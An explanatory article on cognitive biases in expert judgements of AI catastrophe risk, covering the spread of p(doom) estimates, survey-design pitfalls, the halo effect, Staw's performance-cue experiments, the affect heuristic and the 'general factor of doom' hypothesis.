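# Cognitive biases in expert judgements of AI risk factors and outcome scenarios

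## What are AI experts asked to judge, and what would count as a bias?

Survey researchers, journalists and governments regularly ask people who build or study artificial intelligence how likely it is to end in catastrophe, which causes would contribute most, and what would follow if a given scenario came about. These experts have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they rely on judgement, which is prone to systematic errors called cognitive biases. The most important bias here is that experts who already expect AI to turn out badly, or well, may let that expectation influence how they rate each risk factor. A risk factor is a condition, such as weak oversight or a race between developers, that raises the probability of a bad outcome. Psychologists have found the same general pattern in judgements of other things and call it the halo effect. No known experiment has directly tested for it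 in AI experts, and much of the evidence comes from psychology and other fields of risk.

### The current spread of estimates

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, and published values cover nearly the whole range from zero to one. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports 99.99% for the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, gives no number but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes figures between these two views from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic.

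Surveys tend to produce lower risk estimates than those given by people who speak publicly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the best-known survey result, from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and other forecasters called LEAP, asked about catastrophe in May and June 2026. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the expert medians. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* draws on 272 experts who rated 24 kinds of risk separately.

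| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom", undefined | no date | Scribner |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | no date | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | within a decade | Axios |
| AI researchers, 2023 | median 5%, mean 16.2% | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
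| LEAP experts, 2026 | median 0.3%, 2%, 5% | AI-caused catastrophe in which over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 272 experts | at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | for example, over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of democratic norms | 2030 | MIT |

Some of this spread comes from different thresholds rather than disagreement. For 2030, the MIT panel gave 10% and the LEAP experts gave 0.3%, but the LEAP question requires more than 800 million deaths at today's population, while one very expensive cyberattack could satisfy the MIT definition. The LEAP experts also gave a high probability when the threshold was lower, with a median of 62% for an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

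Definitions also change as people repeat one another's figures. Amodei spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute restated this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which is a narrower outcome and adds a time limit.

Such figures used to circulate mainly among researchers. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him and added the estimate in the table. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that politicians of both American parties were calling for action within days. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) describes their proposals, including a bill to require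 a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems and a planned bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. House Republican leaders showed no urgency, and one senior Democrat said anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Such estimates can also affect regulation. MIT's researchers argue that most established risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and require countermeasures.

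A legislator can learn little about which bill to support from a headline probability of AI catastrophe, or p(doom). A kill switch helps if AI systems escape control, but does almost nothing about a person who uses an obedient system to build a weapon. Legislators need a view about causes to choose between remedies, and that view comes mostly from the same people who estimate p(doom).

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

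The 2023 survey asked respondents an outcome question, namely how likely they thought AI progress was to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. Each answer is a single number, and in principle future events will settle the question.

Other questions ask experts to judge causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how, in the spring of 2026, the LEAP panel considered which factors will enable or block artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work) by 2040. A parallel question about failure would be, "How important is weak oversight as a cause of a bad outcome, from 1 to 5?" The answer is an importance rating, and later events cannot show directly that a 4 should have been a 3.

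A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that a stated scenario holds. The LEAP experts' median probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 was 5% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and 1% if AI remains merely a capable assistant. Neither figure measures how likely its scenario is, so a respondent can give a high conditional forecast and a low overall one. Readers easily confuse the two. For example, if a researcher puts the chance of extinction at 70% assuming no regulation or slowdown comes first, a reader who drops that condition will mistake the 70% for the researcher's overall p(doom).

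A conditional forecast is not a claim about causes. In a world of rapid progress, companies may also race harder and governments may lag further behind, and a forecaster can count all of that. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that its scenarios help to "partially identify" the risk that rapid progress adds.

Confusing the tasks can make experts appear to disagree when they may not. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers given by 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them, while the most common answer, malicious use, drew about 11%. The paper treats this as a corrective to the focus on extinction. But a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and thinks mass disinformation is nearly certain may well name disinformation, so the 3% and the 2023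 survey's median of 5% could both accurately reflect the same researchers' views.

O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. This is a fair warning against reading a median as a measurement, but a weaker argument against collecting the numbers at all, because vague answers are much harder to check against each other.

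### Recognising a bias before the outcome is known

Contradictory forecasts are one sign of bias, even when nobody knows the right answer. AI cannot be more likely to cause a catastrophe than all causes taken together, and an overall forecast has to lie between the forecasts for the safest and most dangerous scenarios that make it up. The LEAP medians pass both checks, though medians can hide individuals who fail. Given rapid progress, experts put 10% on an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and 15% on a catastrophe from any cause. Their overall forecast for 2050 is 2%, which falls between 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Consistent forecasts can also be wrong, since a person could hold a whole set of small probabilities ten times too high without contradicting themselves.

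Answers may also shift with irrelevant features of the question, such as its position in the survey or wording changes that don't alter its meaning. The 2023 survey allows a rough check. According to the *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which ran the survey, everyone who completed it answered two questions about extinction-like outcomes, drawn from four versions. The median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. AI Impacts calls the finding robust, but the versions did not mean exactly the same thing, so neither the matching medians nor the higher one clearly shows whether irrelevant features affect answers.

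Some related questions already have known answers. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, generalists selected for their record of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 38 of the 172 questions as resolved, on subjects from renewable energy to AI benchmarks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did equally well on them overall. These results give no reason to prefer either group's view of the long term based on short-term accuracy.

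Forecasters who are pessimistic about AI can still be accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts on benchmarks of AI research and development were mostly right.

The LEAP panel seems to have underestimated AI progress on one such question. In April and May 2026, its members forecast the longest software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had already happened. Superforecasters had forecast 3.5 hours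 and members of the public 3 hours, which suggests that all three groups guessed too low.

Track records of this kind help test experts' judgements about outcomes but provide only weak evidence about their judgements of causes. A resolved benchmark question cannot show how much weak oversight would contribute to a catastrophe that has not occurred. Testing importance ratings for bias therefore depends on checking whether they contradict each other or shift with irrelevant features.

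Bias is also distinct from noise. Bias is error that people share in one direction, and noise is the scatter in their answers. Suppose three forecasters judge an event whose true probability is 10%. If they answer 5%, 10% and 15%, their errors cancel and the average is right. If they answer 18%, 20% and 22%, they agree more closely, but their average is ten percentage points too high. Mean squared error is the square of the shared error plus the variance, which gives 0 + 16.7 for the first group and 100 + 2.7 for the second, in squared percentage points. Adding more forecasters of the same kind reduces the effect of scatter on the average but doesn't reduce the shared error.

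The wide range of p(doom) values therefore doesn't prove bias. Noise may explain much of it, and Hinton told CNN that anybody who produces such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". A gap between two groups is hardly better evidence. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. However, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes that the audience was self-selected, the wording and answer format were different, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

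If experts' expectations about the outcome influenced how they rated its causes, the bias would be harder to spot than either, because it would raise pessimists' ratings and lower optimists'. These errors could cancel out, leaving an accurate group average that hides how nearly every expert's ratings were distorted in the direction of their own expectation.

### What "important" can mean

Even a perfect reasoner might rate causes in line with expected outcomes, depending on how that reasoner reads the word "important". Suppose a risk factor, say a race between developers, is present with probability 0.4. Failure has probability 0.30 if the race happens and 0.10 if it does not. The overall risk is then

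0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.18.

The factor raises the probability of failure by 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. Removing it would lower the risk from 0.18 to 0.10, a reduction of 0.08 / 0.18, or 44%. This assumes that the race itself causes the damage and does not merely accompany the cause. An optimist might agree about everything except the general level of danger, and divide both failure probabilities by ten.

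| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Failure with the factor | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Failure without it | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Overall risk | 0.18 | 0.018 |
| Difference the factor makes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Share of risk removed with the factor | 44% | 44% |
| Share of failures in which the factor is present | 67% | 67% |

If both of them take "important" to mean the difference the factor makes, the pessimist should rate it far higher, and neither is mistaken, but if both take it to mean the share of risk, their ratings should match. If a survey leaves the word undefined, each respondent can choose a meaning, and pessimism could then correlate with importance ratings even if no respondent is biased.

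For an extreme pessimist, the link can reverse, because there is little room left for any one factor to make things worse. Someone who puts the overall risk at 99.99% and gives this same factor a 0.4 chance of being present must put the risk without it above 99.98%. The factor can then make a difference of less than 0.02 of a percentage point, so rating it "very important" in that sense would contradict the p(doom). This limit does not apply to factors that are almost certain to be present, since the pessimist may believe that the world would be safe in the unlikely case that they are absent.

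The choice of meaning can change rankings in real data too. Treat rapid AI progress as the factor and take the LEAP expert medians. By 2030, moving from the slow to the rapid scenario raises the probability of an AI-related catastrophe from 0.08% to 1%, which multiplies it by more than twelve and adds less than one percentage point. By 2050 the rise is from 1% to 5%, a factor of five but an addition of four points. Rapid progress matters more for the nearer date on one reading and more for the later date on the other. (Ratios of medians are crude, since different people may sit at the middle of each distribution.)

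Respondents may also take a question about importance to be about priorities, such as what deserves money or who ought to act. MIT's researchers partly guarded against this when they asked about companies, governments and other actors. They split responsibility into an obligation to lead, the capability to act, and causal influence, which they defined as how far an actor "causes or contributes to the harms". This separates causing harm from having a duty to prevent it, but leaves unclear whether "contributes" means the difference an actor makes to the harms or its share in causing them.

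### Other biases proposed for AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, listed many candidate biases in a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases and global risks. They include availability (judging things more likely when examples come easily to mind), the conjunction fallacy (judging a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that contains it), confirmation bias, anchoring on an arbitrary number, overconfidence, and the affect heuristic (judging risks and benefits by how good or bad something feels). Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, drafted a shorter list in 2018 from effects that had replicated well. Critch was thinking of developers who misjudge their own systems because of the illusion of control (overrating their control over events), optimism bias (believing that misfortune happens to other people), and the mere-exposure effect (growing fond of whatever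 they see every day). Critch's list also includes scope insensitivity, a failure to respond to differences in scale.

Not all of these biases directly affect ratings of causes. Optimism bias and mere exposure first affect the outcome an expert expects, and would change the ratings of separate causes only through some other mechanism. The affect heuristic could be that mechanism, since a person can answer every question based on a single feeling about AI. Availability and the conjunction fallacy have narrower effects, raising the rating of whichever cause has recently been in the news or is presented in a vivid story. Illusion of control is narrower still, since a developer who overrates the company's control over its systems will underrate weak oversight in particular, but might judge misuse by criminals quite realistically. Scope insensitivity makes ratings less responsive to the size of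 a risk, so a factor that adds twenty percentage points of risk and one that adds two may both receive a 4. In a table with a row for each expert and a column for each cause, a feeling about AI as a whole would shift a person's entire row, while a vivid news story would raise one column for everybody who read it.

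## What is the halo effect, and does knowing an outcome change how its causes are rated?

In 1920 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of different qualities tended to rise and fall together in the scores army officers had given their men during the First World War. The officers had scored each man separately on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's scores for intelligence had a correlation of 0.64 with character, 0.58 with leadership and 0.51 with physique, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It is hard to see why intelligence would be so strongly related to physique, although it may well make a cadet a better leader.

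Thorndike complained that such correlations were too high and too even. A general opinion of a person could produce both features. Suppose each score is the sum of what the officer sees of that quality and the officer's overall opinion of the man. Suppose also that the qualities are unrelated to each other and to the opinion, and that every part has a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 2, and any two scores have a covariance of 1 because they contain the same opinion. Every pair of scores therefore correlates at 1/2, whether it is physique and intelligence or character and intelligence. Thorndike concluded, as quoted in CiteOriginal, that raters were "unable to treat an individual as a compound of separate qualities".

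High correlations between ratings of a person's qualities do not prove a halo effect, because the qualities may really go together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, point out that people with pleasant personalities might be better looking on average. Differences in taste could also produce the correlations. A football player may like hearty manners and brawn, while a drama student prefers wit and a lean build. If hearty people tend to be brawny and witty people lean, both students will find the people they like good-looking, even though the judgements of personality and looks have not influenced each other.

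Nisbett and Wilson therefore changed the general impression themselves and held everything else as constant as they could. They filmed two interviews with the same Belgian psychology instructor, who spoke English with a strong accent. In one he was warm, respectful of his students and enthusiastic about his subject. In the other he was cold and distrustful, and said he set weekly quizzes because students could not be trusted to do the reading. Each interview lasted about seven minutes, and 118 University of Michigan students each watched one.

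The students' average liking for the teacher was 5.48 on an eight-point scale after the warm interview and 3.18 after the cold one. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Opinion of his accent was about evenly divided after the warm interview, but the overwhelming majority found it irritating after the cold one.

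The teacher might have smiled more when acting friendly, so Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to 34 other students. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, which suggests that what he said had changed how the first group thought he looked. The silent films could not rule out that he softened his accent in the warm interview.

The students did not notice the influence. When Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of them whether their liking for the teacher had affected their other ratings, most said that it had not. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold version said that all three had made them like him less. This was close to the opposite of what had happened, since the researchers had manipulated how much the students liked him. When pressed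 afterwards, most students still denied the influence, some of them heatedly. Asking AI experts whether their pessimism affects their ratings of causes is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

Part of the difference in ratings could be a sensible prediction rather than bias. Students had to say how they would feel about each characteristic if they took a course from this teacher, and someone could reasonably expect the same accent to be more grating after a term with an unpleasant teacher.

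Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak halo effect, in which people use a general impression to fill gaps in what they know, from a strong one, in which that impression alters their judgement of things they can assess well without it. Their experiment tested for the strong effect. They also describe an earlier study by Landy and Sigall, in which male students gave an essay higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it, especially if the essay was poor. An expert who rates weak oversight as a cause of AI catastrophe has no such material to assess directly, so the weak effect would be enough to shape the rating. The weak effect is also harder to call a mistake, because people often have good reason to fill gaps from their general view of a subject.

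### Random news of success or failure

Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, ran an experiment on how people explain good and bad results. He reported it in *Attribution of the "causes" of performance* (Staw, 1974), a working paper that became a journal article in 1975. The paper offered a new interpretation of a common kind of research on organisations. Researchers would ask members to describe their group, find that successful groups described themselves as close-knit or well motivated, and infer that these qualities helped them succeed. Staw suspected that members were inferring these qualities from how well their group had done.

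Rosenzweig (2009), in *L'effet halo, ou les mirages de la performance*, describes an experiment by Staw in which about a hundred students, divided into small groups, forecast a real company's sales and profits from its past accounts. Staw collected their answers and left, supposedly to mark them. Staw then returned and told half the groups, chosen at random, that their results were excellent and the other half that theirs were very bad. Afterwards, the students filled in a questionnaire about how their group had worked.

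People who had heard good news described good communication, receptive colleagues and strong motivation, and said they had enjoyed themselves. Those who had heard bad news criticised the way their group had worked. Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, adds that the groups had done about equally well. Because of random assignment, the difference in their descriptions must have come from the news rather than from how they had worked together.

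Collins wonders in a book review, *Rosenzweig's The Halo Effect*, whether anyone has replicated Staw's result. Downey, Chacko and McElroy (1979) replicated it almost exactly with newly formed groups. They also tested groups that had worked together for 12 weeks, expecting people who knew each other to rely less on an outsider's verdict. Shared experience made less difference than they expected.

McElroy, a member of that team, then ran a more elaborate test, reported in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research* (1979). He put 164 students into groups of four, each with an accomplice who acted as leader from a script. Two members folded complicated paper spacecraft while the other two observed. After five minutes, an experimenter told each group, at random, that it looked like one of the best so far or one of the worst. Output did not differ significantly, at 3.60 acceptable craft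 for the groups told they were among the best and 3.05 for the others. The groups that received the praise had lost slightly more of the game's imaginary money.

McElroy's students then described their groups. The scales in the table have different lengths, so a larger gap in one row does not necessarily mean a larger effect.

| Quality | Mean after good news | Mean after bad news | Gap | Statistically significant |
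|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 27.95 | 26.33 | 1.62 | yes |
| Communication | 16.71 | 16.24 | 0.47 | no |
| Leader's organisation of the work | 28.19 | 24.01 | 4.18 | yes |
| Leader's consideration for members | 30.93 | 27.77 | 3.16 | yes |
| Members' ability | 24.47 | 21.03 | 3.44 | yes |
| Members' motivation | 18.91 | 18.05 | 0.86 | yes |

The lack of an effect on communication counts against Staw's result for that quality, though the other ratings moved as expected. The ratings of the leader are the most striking, because the leader was following instructions unrelated to the news. McElroy analysed individuals even though whole groups had received the same news, which can make chance differences look significant. When McElroy repeated the analysis on 144 of the students with a method that allowed for the groups, only four of 66 significance tests came out differently.

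McElroy had also expected the observers to be less swayed than the people doing the folding, because observers had little of their own work to defend and could watch the whole process. However, only four of 27 tests showed that a student's role, the style of the group or a personality trait significantly altered the effect of the news. Observers were not consistently less swayed.

Vanity could explain part of these results, since people like to take credit for success. *Attributing the causes of group performance* cites research which found that people flatter themselves less when they expect to face a similar task again, because a later failure could embarrass them. McElroy's students expected two more rounds of production and still changed their descriptions, so vanity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

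### When is it reasonable to work backwards from a result?

Some of the shift in these experiments is what a good reasoner would do. Suppose half of all groups communicate well, and that 60% of those groups succeed compared with 40% of the rest. Someone who knows nothing else about a group and learns that it succeeded should raise the probability that it communicated well from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 60%.

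News of failure should lower it to 40%. The news in the experiments was false, but the students had no particular reason to doubt it. The argument that their answers were biased is that they had heard their group communicate, which should have counted for much more than a stranger's brief verdict. This argument is weaker for ability, because a good result is fairly direct evidence of ability.

Even if every group member reasons perfectly, a rating that already takes the group's result into account cannot serve as independent evidence of what caused that result. *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance*, which pooled earlier studies, found a small positive relation between cohesion and performance overall. The relation was stronger when researchers relied on members' perceptions of cohesion than when they created cohesion experimentally. This difference would be expected if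 learning of success improves people's opinion of their group, but the experimenters' attempts to create cohesion may instead have been too weak to affect performance much.

The same problem could affect importance ratings for AI risk. If pessimists rate weak oversight as highly important partly because they expect a catastrophe, researchers cannot use those ratings to show that weak oversight justifies the pessimism.

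However, Staw's students differ from AI experts in two important ways. The students rated how much of a quality their group had, not how much that quality had contributed to the result. The equivalent for AI would be to ask how weak oversight is, and a person could exaggerate that weakness without exaggerating how much it contributes to the outcome. The students were also assigned an outcome at random, whereas an AI expert's expectation may have come from years of thinking about causes such as weak oversight, in which case a link between the expectation and the ratings of those causes is simply the result of the expert's reasoning.

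Hindsight bias and outcome bias also come from knowing how something turned out. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem to have been more likely all along. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told a particular outcome rated it as more probable than did those who read the same account without an ending. Outcome bias changes how people judge the quality of a decision. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people thought worse of a surgeon's decision to operate if the patient died, even though the surgeon had known the same facts beforehand.

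Staw's students were instead describing the process that led to the result. Martell, Guzzo and Willis (1995), in *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect*, use people's informal theories about groups to explain why knowing the result changed their descriptions. When raters hear that a group succeeded, they think of what a successful group is supposed to be like and describe that. Nobody yet knows how AI will turn out, so a similar effect among AI experts would have to come from the outcome they expect.

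### Explanations of corporate success

Phil Rosenzweig, a business professor, used Staw's result to criticize some best-selling management books. *In Search of Excellence* (1982) identified 43 outstanding American companies and eight practices they seemed to share, such as staying close to the customer. *Built to Last* (1994) improved on this by matching each of 18 exceptional companies with a less successful competitor, and drew on more than 100 books and 3,000 documents. But both relied heavily on press articles and interviews from people who already knew which companies were doing well. Rosenzweig argues that these people would describe a successful company as customer-focused whether or not its focus on customers had made it successful.

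Coverage of the computer maker Dell shows how quickly such descriptions can change. In February 2005 Dell topped *Fortune*'s list of the world's most admired companies. Two years later its results had worsened, and commentators blamed complacency and reluctance to change. Rosenzweig points out that Dell had been moving into storage, printers and televisions, which a complacent company would be unlikely to do.

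Still, "complacency" is vague enough that the critics might have been right. Rosenzweig describes a better example, a survey of callers to a Vodafone helpline. An automated system answered all the calls, and everyone waited the same time. Among callers whose problem was solved in the first call, 58% said they had waited only a short time for an answer and 4% said they had waited too long. Among the other callers, the figures were 36% and 18%.

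Rosenzweig also notes that the companies in the books soon lost their lead. Of 35 companies in *In Search of Excellence* with available data, 30 became less profitable over the next five years. This is weaker evidence for a halo effect than the helpline survey. Companies chosen for exceptional results have usually had some good luck, so most would do less well afterward even if the authors had correctly identified the causes of their success.

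According to Collins, Rosenzweig thinks that people who answer nine questions about a company give their general impression nine times. Jeffrey Heninger has suggested something similar about AI experts, under the name "general factor of doom". If experts do this, a longer questionnaire will not help, because they will give the same opinion in answer to each new question.

### How a feeling can link risk and benefit

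People can form a general impression of a technology just by liking or disliking it, without hearing of any success or failure. Since the 1970s, risk researchers have repeatedly found that people who think a technology is very useful tend to think it is safe, and that people see risky technologies as less useful. Yet the opposite relation is probably more common in the real world, because societies put up with dangerous technologies such as cars and strong medicines when they are useful, and tend to abandon those that are both dangerous and useless.

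In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Melissa Finucane and colleagues proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology, such as nuclear power, by the good or bad feeling it first gives them, instead of working through the evidence. A bad feeling leads them to rate the risk high and the benefit low. On this account, the two judgements move in opposite directions even though neither has directly influenced the other.

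Finucane and colleagues tested this in two ways. One was to hurry people, which should strengthen the inverse link if people fall back on feelings when they can't think carefully. The link did become stronger. This result is more persuasive because haste also makes people careless, and careless answers would normally weaken a correlation.

For the other test, Finucane and colleagues gave people short passages about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each passage described either the benefits or the risks as high or low, and did not mention the other. They predicted that reading about high benefits would make people feel better about the technology and so judge it less risky, and that reading about high risks would likewise make people judge it less beneficial. The judgements shifted broadly as predicted, and Emir Efendić and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated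 the experiment in 2021 with more than 1,500 people.

The passages changed judgements of something they did not mention, but feelings are not the only possible reason. A reader who learns that natural gas is extremely useful might infer that companies have had plenty of money and motivation to make it safe. The time-pressure experiment is harder to explain this way, since people usually draw fewer inferences when they are in a hurry.

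Finucane and colleagues asked participants to judge the overall risks and benefits of technologies, not the causes of a particular outcome, so they did not test whether a single feeling also links ratings of separate risk factors.

### Does expertise protect against it?

Students and members of the public may rely on feelings about nuclear power because they know little else about it. Paul Slovic and colleagues tested whether specialists do the same by surveying members of the British Toxicological Society, whose job is to assess how harmful substances are. The toxicologists also tended to rate things as less beneficial when they rated them as riskier.

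In another study, toxicologists gave a quick, intuitive rating from bad to good for each of 30 items, including benzene, aspirin and second-hand cigarette smoke. They then judged the risk from a tiny exposure, less than one hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. They saw more risk in the items they had rated as bad, although one might expect them to rate every item as about equally safe at such a low dose. Of the 97 toxicologists, 95 showed this pattern, and the median correlation between how good they rated an item and how risky they judged it was −0.50.

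Feelings may not be the only cause of this pattern. A toxicologist who calls benzene "bad" is partly reporting knowledge that it causes cancer. Some toxicologists also believe that certain carcinogens have no completely safe dose, so they could consistently rate a trace of benzene as riskier than a trace of aspirin. However, the toxicologists with the strongest inverse relation between risk and benefit also tended to have the closest match between feeling and risk in the low-dose task, as one would expect if some specialists rely on feelings more than others do. Expertise evidently does not remove the effect, though it may reduce it.

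The inverse link also depends on how researchers measure it. Someone who reads "benefit" as benefit minus harm will by definition give risky technologies lower benefit scores. Question order could also matter, because a person who has just rated a technology as risky may want the next answer to be consistent with that rating. Kenny Skagerlund and colleagues tested a related possibility in 2020 by comparing joint and separate judgements of risk and benefit, and found the inverse correlation with both methods.

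Averages can hide a further complication. Suppose two people rate gas and nuclear power from 1 to 7.

| | Gas: risk, benefit | Nuclear: risk, benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |
| Sceptic | 5, 1 | 6, 2 |

Suppose two people both think nuclear power is riskier and more beneficial than gas. Each person gives the riskier technology the higher benefit rating, but the person whose average risk rating is higher may still have the lower average benefit rating. Correlations between technologies and correlations between people therefore measure different things. The correlation between people is more relevant to whether an expert's overall outlook on AI affects all of that expert's ratings.

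### AI academics and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) report correlations of this kind for AI in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They surveyed 119 academics who work on AI and 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated a random 15 out of 71 very short scenarios, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". For each scenario, respondents judged how likely it was within ten years, how risky and how useful it would be, and its "value", meaning whether they would consider it positive or negative if it came true.

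They averaged each person's ratings and used a regression to measure how well risk and benefit predicted value. The weights in the table show how strongly each one predicts value when the other stays the same.

| | AI academics | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between risk and benefit | −0.295 | −0.639 |
| Weight of risk in predicting value | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Weight of benefit in predicting value | 0.623 | 0.703 |
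| Variation in value that risk and benefit explain | 55% | 82% |
| Correlation between likelihood and value | 0.393 | 0.039 |

Benefit mattered about three times as much as risk for the academics and about twice as much for the public. The academics' judgements of risk and benefit were also much less closely linked than the public's, which might suggest that expertise helps people judge the two separately. However, academics who thought the scenarios more likely also tended to view them more positively, while the public showed almost no such relation. This could be wishful thinking, or people who expect AI to succeed may choose to work on it.

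The survey's format probably encouraged quick reactions. The academics took a median of 9.5 minutes to give 75 ratings, five for each of 15 scenarios, which is less than eight seconds per rating. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they captured feelings more than careful deliberation. They also asked separately about risk to the respondent and risk to society, but dropped the second question from their analysis because the answers were so strongly correlated. This resembles the halo effect Thorndike described, although a development that seriously harms society may well harm the people living in it too.

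None of these correlations proves a halo effect. People should consider risk and benefit when judging whether a development would be good or bad, so a strong correlation between either one and value may show only that they did. A correlation between risk and benefit can also be reasonable for many of the scenarios. For example, almost anyone would rate the destruction of humanity as both harmful and without benefit.

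Another difficulty is that the scenarios were selected at random, so some respondents would have received a grimmer set of 15 than others. Their average ratings would be higher for risk and lower for benefit and value, even if all respondents held the same opinion of every scenario. People's averages would therefore show some correlation without any difference in their general outlook on AI.

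## Do AI experts who expect a bad outcome rate its causes differently?

No known survey has compared how pessimistic and optimistic AI experts rate the causes of both failure and success. The evidence on whether experts' expectations affect their views of causes is therefore indirect. It comes from surveys run for other purposes and from a hypothesis that nobody has properly tested.

Two large surveys came close to comparing how optimists and pessimists rate the causes of a bad outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 68% of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms people at every task were more likely than bad ones. More than half of the researchers thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. An analyst could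 check whether the pessimists were more concerned than the optimists about every development, including those that have little to do with extinction. But the comparison would cover only ways AI could go wrong, and someone can be very concerned about inequality without thinking it would contribute to a catastrophe.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results from the MIT panel. One of the 24 risks, a race between developers or states, is a typical risk factor. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 and a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were. AI systems with dangerous capabilities also scored 3.49 for severity, with a 21.5% chance of catastrophe. These averages cannot show whether the experts who worried most about a race also worried most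 about the other risks, though individual answers might. The study's data are public.

The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was above 5% for all 24 risks, even assuming organisations would take practical steps to reduce them. General pessimism could explain this, but so could averaging. If nine experts think a risk has no chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth says 60%, the average is 6%. The experts also saw one another's ratings and reasons over three rounds, which may have made their answers more alike.

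### The general factor of doom

Jeffrey Heninger's hypothesis about AI experts began with a puzzling survey result about climate change. In 2019 Astrid Dannenberg and Sonja Zitzelsberger published a survey of more than 700 negotiators and scientists involved in international climate policy. Respondents who expected severe global damage and had little confidence in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering, which is deliberate intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. This seemed backwards to Heninger (2022, *Against a General Factor of Doom*), because people who think the current plan is failing should be more willing to consider another one.

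Heninger guessed that each expert first forms an overall sense of how badly climate change will go, and then uses it to answer questions about damage, emissions and geoengineering. Heninger called this sense a "general factor of doom". Heninger thought experts would do better to answer the specific questions separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate the probability of disaster.

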